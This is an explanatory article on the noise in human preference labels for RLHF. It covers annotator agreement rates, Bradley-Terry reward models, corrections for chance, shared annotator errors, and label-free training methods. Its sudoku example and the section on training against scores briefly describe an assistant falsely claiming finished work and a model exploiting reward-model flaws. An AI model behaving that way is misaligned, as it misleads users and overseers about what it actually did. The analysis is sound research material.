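# How noisy human preference labels are, and whether label-free methods beat them

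## How preference labels are made and what can replace them

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, developers tune the base model into an assistant, and much of that tuning uses preference labels. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge found better. The standard way to use these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with making ChatGPT's success possible.

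Preference labels are used for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a poem. People can also reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book.

The labels are noisy, though. The people who give them, called annotators, often disagree about the same pair, and some of their choices are plain mistakes. Several research groups have therefore tried label-free methods, which train a model on labels or rewards from a model instead of human labels for the task. Some of these groups report results that match or beat those from human labels. This raises the questions of how often human preference labels are wrong and by what standard a label-free method has done better. The second question needs care because the standard, like the labels being tested, often comes from human judgment.

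### One label from start to finish

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair of answers from Alpaca, a public dataset of user requests and answers. The request is to design a medium-level sudoku puzzle. Answer A reads, "Done! Attached is a medium-level sudoku puzzle I designed." Answer B explains that a sudoku has 81 squares in a 9 by 9 grid and that the first step is to look for empty cells and fill in the numbers 1 to 9. A plain text answer has no attachment, so A is false. B is roughly true, but as printed it contains no puzzle either.

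*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known public account of how a company turns such pairs into labels. It describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test to select them. It gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model, and the contractors wrote the rest.

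For each prompt, an annotator saw four to nine sampled answers, rated each from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for specific faults (such as ignoring the instruction or giving harmful advice), and then ranked them all. A published screenshot of the interface shows a timer at 5 minutes 39 seconds, which gives some idea of the pace but is not an average. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 preference labels. These labels are not independent, since misreading the prompt once can skew them all. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they switched to processing all pairs from one prompt together.

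The right label depends on the annotator's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Under the evaluation instructions, B should beat A because A reports work that nobody did. The choice is less clear under the training instructions, because an annotator who assumes the attachment is there will pick A, while one who notices that it is missing may pick B or call a tie. Two annotators can therefore disagree without either being careless. Annotators also have to guess what the person who asked for the sudoku wanted.

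The last step is to record the choice, which loses detail. Interfaces often offer a graded scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie option, which Anthropic used for its early Claude models. Almost everyone then reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" for training, so a hesitant vote for B and an emphatic one become the same record. OpenAI's interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the team dropped them before training.

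### From choices to scores

The labels train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, the part that predicts words, with a layer that produces the number. The link between scores and labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison:

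P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores. The sigmoid function, σ, turns the difference r(A) − r(B), which can be any number, into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change P, because the difference stays the same.

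Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model currently scores B one point above A, a label for B adds a penalty of 0.31, while a label for A adds 1.31 and pushes the two scores closer together. If ten annotators judged the sudoku pair and seven chose B, the total penalty would be lowest with B ahead by ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points. The three labels for A only reduce B's lead.

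In other words, the Bradley-Terry model treats conflicting labels as chance variation around one underlying score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what this takes for granted about annotators:

1. Every answer has one fixed true value.
2. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks whichever total is higher.
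3. The difference between the two biases is a random draw from a bell-like curve (the logistic distribution) centered on zero, and the curve is the same for every pair.

The third assumption, that biases center on zero, matters most. If it holds, the biases are random error, which varies from annotator to annotator and averages out with more labels. But if annotators on average overrate confident answers like A by some amount m, the fitted gap between A and B settles at r(A) − r(B) + m, however many labels are collected. In the formula, this shared error looks the same as a real difference in quality.

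*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions that real data often violate: preferences are transitive (someone who ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C), a single number captures them, and it doesn't matter who the annotator is. Lambert similarly criticizes reducing helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste to one score.

Chance variation alone does surprisingly little harm. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend that the theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. Because the simulation generated its noise from the formula, the result doesn't show whether shared error would do as little harm.

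Another weakness of real datasets is that ten annotators rarely see the same pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Chatbot Arena compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, with each model appearing in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modeling, annotators typically compare each answer with only one other answer, once. The reward model can therefore average only across similar answers to different prompts, so it learns what kinds of answer annotators tend to choose.

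### Training against the scores

In the final step the model under training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this for 256,000 rounds on about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The quantity they maximized was, in its basic form,

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is its score. The terms π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to that answer, and β (0.02 in their runs) sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and optimizing hard against it exploits its flaws.

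No annotator scores the answers at this stage, so mistakes in the labels can carry over into the trained assistant. If annotators had regularly been misled by answers like A, the reward model would give high scores to answers that claim the work is finished, and the trained assistant would make such claims more often.

Even so, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. Contractors who had labeled none of the training data favored it at about the same rate. These results show that the pipeline produced what annotators like, but not that annotators like the right things. Some evidence that they do comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, where InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

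### What counts as the correct label

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers only methods in which human feedback is the sole source of truth about the goal. If that is taken strictly, a label can be unusual but not wrong. To call a label wrong, researchers need a gold label, which is the label a benchmark treats as correct. Gold labels come from four sources, and "80% accurate" means something different with each.

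An *answer key* is the most reliable source of labels. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, comes with worked solutions, and TruthfulQA comes with answer choices already marked correct or incorrect. But someone had to write the key, and turning it into labels can take further judgment. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether every step of a GSM8K solution was right, so they had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each step against the worked solution, which means their gold standard for math rests partly on a model's judgment.

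An *expert* can answer questions that have a right answer but no answer key, such as which of two replies about a drug interaction is safer. The label's accuracy depends on the expert's knowledge and attention, and expertise may not help much on matters of taste.

*One annotator* is the cheapest and least reliable source of gold labels. Researchers often test a reward model on a held-out part of a dataset, which treats each annotator's choice as the correct answer. The InstructGPT reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other annotators. Neither figure measures how often the reward models picked the better answer. If single labels are right 80% of the time, a reward model that always picks the better answer scores 80%, and one that copies the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, can score higher.

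Taking the majority vote of several annotators removes much of the random error in their labels but not the error they share. In Alpaca, as Wen and colleagues used it, each training pair carries one person's label, while the gold label for each test pair is the majority vote of four people. A method that beats human labels on this test matches the pooled opinion of four annotators more closely than a model trained on single opinions does. That is a real achievement, but it cannot show that the method detects something the four annotators missed.

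### Replacing the annotator

Preference data can depend on human labels even when no annotator ranks the answers. In mathematics, developers can build preference pairs automatically by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one. For a request such as "respond in all lowercase", a few lines of code can check which answer complied. Both methods still need a person to write an answer key or a rule for the task. Label-free methods remove more of the human input, but some keep more of it than others.

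Of the possible replacements, AI-judge labels retain the most human preference information. A developer shows the sudoku pair to a finished chatbot and asks which answer is better. Wen and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o as one of their comparisons, taking the majority of ten verdicts per item. The judge was itself tuned on human feedback, so its labels still reflect human preferences indirectly and may repeat errors that people share. According to Lambert, academic work finds that preference data from AI judges performs comparably to human data, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. These two observations are hard to reconcile unless the laboratories' data is much better than what academics can buy.

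Unsupervised labels come from a base model that has not been tuned on human feedback and is shown no correct labels for the task. The main example is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm from Wen and colleagues that searches for the set of labels that is most mutually predictable and logically consistent according to the base model. For the sudoku pair, it would choose "A is better" or "B is better" based on which fits best with the labels on all the other pairs.

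A third group of methods uses no labeled dataset and computes rewards from the model's own answers. A simple version samples many solutions to one math problem and rewards those whose final answer matches the most common one. Other versions reward confidence, measured as low entropy in the model's outputs. Wen and colleagues noted in 2025 that studies of the entropy approach had covered only mathematics and programming, and only particular models from the Qwen family. The voting version is harder to apply to open-ended tasks. If the model is asked to create a sudoku, for example, no two of its puzzles will match, so there is no most common answer to reward.

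None of these methods is free of human input. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls the search for coherent labels unsupervised but classes the full training pipeline around it as semi-supervised. Even computing rewards from a model's own answers leaves people responsible for the following:

- **The pretraining text.** People wrote most of it, and it is full of worked solutions, corrections and opinions about what makes a good answer. It may also include benchmark questions. Wen and colleagues could not check this for Llama, the family of base models in their main experiments, because its pretraining data is not public.
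- **The task description.** Someone collects the prompts and says what the model should do with them. For Alpaca the description was the claim that one response "is more helpful and harmless" than the other, and a different sentence would call for different labels.
- **The consistency rules.** In ICM these say, for example, that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. Counting matching answers needs a rule too, for deciding when two differently written answers are the same.
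- **The labels used for testing.** Training can proceed without gold labels, but a claim that it worked cannot, and on tasks like the sudoku request those labels come from annotators again.

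## How often annotators agree and what that implies about accuracy

The cheapest way to check preference labels is to have two people judge the same pair separately and count how often they agree. This rate, called inter-annotator agreement, can be measured without a gold label. For pairs of model-written answers, it usually falls between 60% and 80% and has changed little since 2020.

The 20% to 40% disagreement rate can differ from the share of labels that are wrong. Two annotators who agree 73% of the time may each be right about 84% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but much less often if they tend to make the same mistakes.

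### Agreement figures since 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports low agreement in an early attempt to collect preference labels for language models. Freelancers from Scale AI picked the best of several text samples. They chose the same sample as one of the authors 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts (both ± 5 points). Random picks match less often among several samples than between two, so these figures look worse than they are when compared with later ones for pairs of answers. The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but found it hard to tell from ratings how well an annotator was doing.

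*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured agreement on pairs of summaries, leaving out every comparison in which a judge was indifferent. In the main evaluations, two annotators agreed 73% of the time. On the summaries that the researchers had labeled most heavily, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers designed the task and still disagreed with one another as often as the annotators did, which suggests that careless annotators aren't the only cause of disagreement. The margins of error for the 77% and 73% figures overlap, so the difference doesn't show that the annotators were better judges than the researchers.

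Similarly, in the InstructGPT project, the screened contractors who labeled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues did not screen a separate group, which labeled none of the training data, but this group agreed more often, at 77.3%. The higher rate could mean that the unscreened contractors were at least as good, or that they relied more on the same simple cues, such as length or a confident tone.

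More recent datasets give similar figures. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) reports 74% agreement between pairs of annotators on a mostly Chinese collection of chat, role-play and writing tasks. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025), people without access to language models relabeled preference pairs first labeled by annotators who could use search engines and chatbots. The new labels matched the old ones on 81% of objective pairs, which mostly concern facts, math or code, and on 76% of subjective ones.

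The most detailed figures come from *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025). Thirty-three graduate students in computer science relabelled 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's widely used public helpful-harmless dataset, with two students per pair. The students had an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality", and could choose answer A, answer B or neither.

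| Source | Task | Annotators compared | Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | Two annotators | Left out | 73% ± 2% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | Annotator and researcher | Left out | 77% ± 2% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | Two researchers | Left out | 73% ± 4% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Customer requests | Two screened contractors | Not given with the figure | 72.6% ± 1.5% |
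| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Customer requests | Two unscreened contractors | Not given with the figure | 77.3% ± 1.3% |
| Quan, 2024 | Chat and writing, mostly Chinese | Two annotators | Not given with the figure | 74% |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Objective pairs | People without AI tools and earlier people with them | Undecidable pairs discarded | 81% |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Subjective pairs | People without AI tools and earlier people with them | Undecidable pairs discarded | 76% |
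| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Helpful-harmless pairs | Two students | Count as a third answer | 59% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Helpful-harmless pairs | Two students | Count as agreeing with anything | 81% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Helpful-harmless pairs | Two students | Left out | About 72% (calculated from the other two) |

The last three rows describe the same labels. The students chose "neither" 20% of the time, and the agreement rate depends heavily on how one counts those votes. The students agreed on 59% of pairs if "neither" matches only another "neither", and on 81% if it matches any answer.

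Comparing the students with the annotators in the older projects requires dropping ties, the pairs on which at least one student chose "neither". The 22-point gap between 59% and 81% is the share of pairs on which exactly one student did so. Since "neither" made up 20% of all labels, both students must have chosen it on about 9% of pairs, which brings ties to about 31%. The other 69% consists of the 50% of pairs on which the students picked the same answer and the 19% on which they picked opposite answers. Their agreement without ties is therefore 72%, almost the same as for Stiennon's annotators and the InstructGPT contractors, who had far more guidance.

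Agreement also depends on which pairs are labeled. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had annotators work on objective, uncontroversial pairs first and throw out those they couldn't decide, which should raise agreement. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier work in which agreement fell as the two answers came closer in quality. It also reports that the answers within a pair are much more alike in the helpful-harmless data than in UltraFeedback, another popular preference dataset. Even good annotators can therefore have a low agreement rate if the pairs are close.

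### Correcting for chance

Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs, so 73% is less impressive than it sounds. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for coin tossing and 1 for perfect agreement. With two options that annotators choose equally often, c is 0.5 and the formula reduces to κ = 2a − 1. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.46. Two annotators would get this kappa if they always chose the same answer on 46% of pairs and tossed coins on the rest.

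It is usually safe to assume that annotators choose the first and second answers equally often, because the order of the answers is arbitrary. Even if two annotators each picked the first answer 60% of the time, they would agree by chance on only 52% of pairs, instead of 50%.

Kappa is most useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of options. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose A, B and "neither" 43%, 37% and 20% of the time, so chance agreement was about 36%. Their 59% agreement on three options gives a kappa of 0.36, and their 72% agreement on two options gives 0.45, so the kappas are closer together than the percentages. The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.40, which treats A against B as a worse disagreement than A against "neither".

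### From agreement to accuracy

Kappa still measures only how well annotators match each other. To get from there to accuracy, suppose that every pair has one right answer, that each annotator finds it with the same probability q on every pair, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a = q² + (1 − q)².

Rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (2q − 1)², and therefore

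q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

For 73% agreement, 2a − 1 is 0.46 and its square root is 0.678, so q is (1 + 0.678)/2, or 0.839. The equation has a second solution, q = 0.161, in which the annotators are wrong 84% of the time. Both solutions give the same agreement rate, so the calculation also assumes that annotators do better than chance.

| Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of a majority of three |
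|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 72% | 81% |
| 63% | 0.26 | 75% | 85% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 84% | 93% |
| 77% | 0.54 | 87% | 95% |
| 81% | 0.62 | 89% | 97% |

Under the assumptions above, 75% agreement corresponds to 85% accuracy, or 15% wrong labels. The disagreement rate is often mistaken for the error rate. Quan, for example, gives 60% to 75% as the typical range of agreement in earlier work and concludes that this introduces "a minimum of 25%" noise into the labels.

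The true minimum error rate is even lower, and it doesn't depend on annotators making mistakes independently. If a pair has a right answer and two annotators choose different answers, exactly one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 25% of pairs, at least 12.5% of their labels are wrong, which is half of Quan's figure. There is no useful maximum, because both annotators can be wrong on the pairs where they agree.

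The assumption that every pair is equally hard is false, because some pairs are obvious and others are close to a coin toss. Let d = 2q − 1 for each pair, so that d is 0 when annotators can only guess and 1 when they are always right. Agreement on a pair is (1 + d²)/2, while accuracy is (1 + d)/2. The agreement rate therefore determines the average of d², but accuracy depends on the average of d.

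Different mixtures of easy and hard pairs can have the same average d² but different accuracies. If all pairs are equally hard, 73% agreement means 84% accuracy, as before. At the other extreme, annotators are always right on 46% of pairs and guess on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, but they are also right only 73% of the time. So if errors are independent and there are no pairs on which most people are wrong, 73% agreement implies an accuracy between 73% and 84%, depending on how difficulty varies.

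### What majority votes add

A majority of three is right when all three annotators are right or exactly two of them are, which has probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

If annotators are right 84% of the time, a majority of three is right 93% of the time, and a majority of five 97%. A majority of four is exactly as accurate as a majority of three if a coin toss settles the 2–2 splits. Dropping those splits would raise accuracy to 98% but lose 11% of the pairs. This affects tests such as the Alpaca test, where the gold labels are majorities of four.

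How much a majority vote improves accuracy depends on where the annotators' errors come from. If annotators know the answer on some pairs and guess at random on the others, a vote among three is no more accurate than a single label. If all pairs are equally hard, the gain is large. Stiennon and colleagues' data fit the second case better. On part of their training data, single annotators matched researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three annotators matched them 77% of the time. Assuming the researchers were 84% accurate, as their own agreement rate suggests, the equal-difficulty model predicts a rise from 72% to 78%, while the random-guessing model predicts no rise. For summaries, much of the disagreement therefore looks like the kind of error that voting removes, and the accuracy of a single label is probably nearer the top of the 73% to 84% range than the bottom. This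 holds only if the researchers and annotators didn't share the same mistakes.

A cheaper approach is to collect two labels per pair and discard the pairs where they differ. If annotators are 84% accurate and their errors are independent, this removes 27% of the pairs, and 96% of the remaining labels are correct. However, the discarded pairs are often the close ones, which may be what a reward model most needs to learn from.

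This kind of filtering also makes agreement useless as a measure of the remaining data's quality. Dsouza and Kovatchev scored each label from −2 (A much better) to +2 (B much better) and removed the pairs on which the two students were three or more points apart, about 13% of the total. Kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. It may be, but removing the largest disagreements would have raised kappa even if those disagreements were due to chance.

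Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimate that each labeled pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, going from one vote to three on 100,000 pairs would add $20,000 to $140,000. Developers can often spend that money on labeling new pairs instead, which is one reason so many datasets have a single label per pair.

### When annotators share the same errors

So far we have assumed that annotators make errors independently, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the wrong answer looks better than it is, like the sudoku reply that claims to have attached a puzzle, and each annotator has an 84% chance of choosing it. In the other 90%, each annotator has an 84% chance of choosing the right answer.

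Two annotators will still agree on 73% of pairs, since they are just as consistent on the traps as elsewhere. The formula still gives 84% accuracy, but the real figure is 77%:

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.77.

Majority voting raises the error rate on traps, the items that most annotators get wrong. A majority of three is wrong on 93% of them, and its accuracy across all items is 84.5% instead of the 93% that the formula gives. Adding more annotators raises overall accuracy toward 90% but never past it. The agreement rate does not show whether there are any traps.

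Language models can agree closely without being accurate. Dsouza and Kovatchev also labeled their 720 pairs with several small models, by recording which answer was more predictable to each model. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for every pair of models but one, which had 0.75. The students reached only 0.43 on a comparable scale. If the models were independent annotators, a kappa of 0.8 would imply that they were right about 95% of the time. But the models agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other. The models probably agreed with each other because they had learned from similar text, and some of the comparisons were between two versions of the same model. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how well current AI judges perform, but agreement between those judges can't be treated as accuracy either.

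Discussion between annotators has a similar effect. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) mentions a 95% agreement rate after discussion in Stiennon and colleagues' project. Quan's annotators also discussed their rankings until they reached a consensus. Discussion can fix real mistakes, for example when one person points out that the attachment is missing, but it can also let the more confident person win. Either way, the final labels are no longer independent, so putting 95% into the formula to get 97% accuracy would be a mistake. The useful figure here is the agreement rate before discussion, which in Quan's case is 74%.

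The Skywork figures need different treatment, because the two sets of labels were not equally good to begin with. If one annotator is right with probability q and the other with probability r, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

Labels from people working without AI tools matched the earlier labels, which were made with search engines and chatbots, on 81% of objective pairs. If the earlier labels were all correct, the people without AI tools were right 81% of the time. If the two sets of labels were equally accurate, each was right 89% of the time. The accuracy of people without AI tools is therefore probably between 81% and 89% on objective pairs. The same calculation gives 76% to 86% on subjective pairs, if it makes sense to speak of accuracy there.

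### When there is no right answer

For many pairs it may not make sense. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that preference data typically have no "true label", because different annotators can legitimately prefer different answers. In their model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. A careful judgment is a random draw from the views of the whole population, a share s of which prefers answer A. The probability of a label for A is then

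ηs + (1 − η)/2.

In this model, 73% agreement can arise in very different ways. Every annotator could be careful, with the population split 84% to 16% on every pair. No label is then a mistake, and the minority labels reflect what 16% of people think. Or the whole population would agree on every pair if it paid attention, but annotators are careful only 68% of the time and otherwise toss a coin, which makes 16% of the labels wrong. The agreement rate and the proportion of minority labels are the same in both cases, but a developer would want to keep the minority labels in the first and remove them in the second.

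One way to distinguish differences in taste from random choices is to check whether annotators are consistent with themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose monitoring this instead of comparing annotators with an expert. Someone with a settled taste should make the same choice when shown the same pair again, while someone choosing at random will reverse it half the time.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's study includes a rough version of this test. At a different time, the same students rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5, with the items in a new order. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched the one the student had stated directly 60% of the time and was the opposite 12% of the time. When two different students compared the same pair directly, they chose opposite answers 19% of the time. Much of the disagreement between people may therefore come from each person being inconsistent,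 though the students might have reversed fewer choices if the question had stayed the same.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found little sign that this instability was concentrated in a few ambiguous pairs that developers could find and remove. The pairs that divided the students when they compared answers were mostly different from the pairs that divided them when they rated answers singly. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement was 0.2. In their data, whether the students disagreed about a pair depended more on how the researchers asked the question than on the pair itself.

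### What a test against noisy labels can measure

Noisy labels distort tests as well as training. Take a predictor, such as a reward model or an AI judge, that picks the better answer with probability p. Researchers score it against labels that are right with probability q. If the errors are independent, the predictor matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured score is

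pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A perfect predictor (p = 1) scores q, the accuracy of the labels. If the labels are 84% accurate, no predictor whose errors are independent of the label errors can score above 84%. With the same labels, a predictor that is right 90% of the time scores 77%, and each additional percentage point of real accuracy adds only about two-thirds of a point to the score.

The formula can also estimate a reward model's accuracy from its agreement with annotators. The InstructGPT reward models agreed 69.6% of the time with annotators whose labels they were not trained on. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies that about 84% of their labels were correct. If the errors were independent, the reward models picked the better answer about 79% of the time, only a little less often than a single annotator. Much of the gap between 69.6% and a perfect score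 therefore comes from errors in the labels.

The ceiling also gives a way to detect errors that a model shares with voters. PPE Preference is a benchmark of about 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The best reward model from Liu, Zeng and colleagues scores 79.8% on it, its lowest score across seven benchmarks. If a model's errors are independent of the voters' errors, its score can't exceed the share of votes that are right. So either at least 79.8% of the votes are right, or the model has picked up some of the voters' biases, which raises its score. The same model scores 87.2% on PPE Correctness, a companion benchmark that has no such ceiling because it uses answer keys. The two benchmarks contain different questions, so noisy votes may explain only part of the difference.

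Scoring predictors by their agreement with annotators gives credit for shared biases, and that credit can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, where 10% of pairs are traps, a predictor that always picks the answer most annotators would choose gets every trap wrong, so it is right only 90% of the time. It still agrees with annotators more often than a predictor that always picks the right answer.

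| Standard of truth | Always right | Copies the typical annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 100% | 90% |
| One annotator's label | 77% | 84% |
| Majority of three | 84.5% | 93% |

Measured against single human labels, the copying predictor scores 7 points higher than a predictor that is 10 points more accurate. Using the majority of three human labels gives better gold labels but widens the copying predictor's lead to almost 9 points.

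When a test uses human gold labels, common human errors can bias a label-free method's score in either direction. The method loses points if it avoids such an error and gains points if it has absorbed the error from its pretraining text, even if it was never shown any preference labels.

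## Why annotators disagree and which errors they share

An annotator who picks the minority answer may want something different from the others, may have no settled view and choose differently another day, or may be the only one who noticed a mistake. Researchers can't use the agreement rate to tell these cases apart, so they have to read the disputed answers or ask the same people again.

### Different tastes and unclear requests

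Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, read disputed pairs from two public datasets to find out what annotators disagreed about. In MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs), four annotators compared the answers in each pair and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs), three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between an annotator's two scores as a preference. They counted a pair as divided if annotators favored different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who found it significantly better.

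The researchers drew up their list of causes from 100 divided pairs per dataset. It has ten causes in four classes.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other imitates its command line | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
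| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | A more or a less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | One answer rejects physical punishment of pets, the other suggests some | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capability | One answer declares a garbled sum impossible, the other tries to interpret it | 4% | 4% |
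| Refusals | Refusing or complying | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | A method for finding prime numbers, offered for a different problem | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because a disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. More than 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request.

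This is good evidence that annotators have legitimate reasons to disagree, but weaker evidence that those reasons caused their choices, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the annotators. In the necklace example, one answer is nearly seven times as long as the other, so length is an obvious explanation, but an annotator clicking at random could have made the same choice. The researchers also left out disagreements in which everyone's preference was slight, which are the most likely to be due to chance. Three of the researchers labeled the causes of disagreement in 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

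### Experts and crowdworkers

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee consistent labels. Two crowdworkers and two experts who had passed a screening labeled each MultiPref pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups on all 10,461 pairs and reports that the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. This figure counts a tie as a separate label, so the closest earlier figure is the 41% disagreement among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students when "neither" counted as a third answer.

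Each group had two annotators, who often disagreed, so a group's majority label depends on how one breaks ties. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the annotators within each group agreed. Experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. The rate of opposite winners was similar in a second dataset, MT-Bench, where the dataset's creators and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

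Jha attributes these reversals to which annotators are hired, but random error could produce about as many. Suppose all four annotators are interchangeable, there are no ties, and any two agree on 73% of pairs, as in several earlier projects. If all pairs are equally hard, the two groups pick opposite winners on about 7% of the pairs where both are unanimous. If annotators instead know the answer to some pairs and guess on the rest, the figure is about 11%. The observed rate of 9.2% is between these two figures.

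Jha also ran three AI judges on the same items, which gave better evidence of a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. If the two groups were interchangeable, a judge should agree with each equally often. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Either the judges and crowdworkers have similar preferences, or the experts' labels are noisier. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but could not test this.

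Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, despite their differences on individual items. A model's win rate is an average over roughly 3,500 comparisons, and changing the annotators reverses some wins and some losses, which partly cancel. If a model wins 60 of 100 comparisons and new annotators reverse five of its wins and four of its losses, nine labels change but the win rate falls by only one point. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Two adjacent models swap ranks only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between their win rates.

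The unchanged ranking was partly luck. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart, and Jha gives them a 38% chance of swapping. With ten models spread over the same range, he estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change place, and with twenty, near certainty. The exact probabilities are doubtful, because he puts the chance of any change in the six-model ranking at 28%, which is hard to reconcile with 38% for a single pair. Still, fitting more models into the same range leaves smaller gaps between them, which makes the ranking easier to reorder.

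Jha expects differences between annotators to matter more for reward models, which learn from individual labels, but did not train any. The argument holds only in part, because reversals in both directions should largely cancel out in reward models too. A consistent preference in one group, such as for longer answers, would not cancel out.

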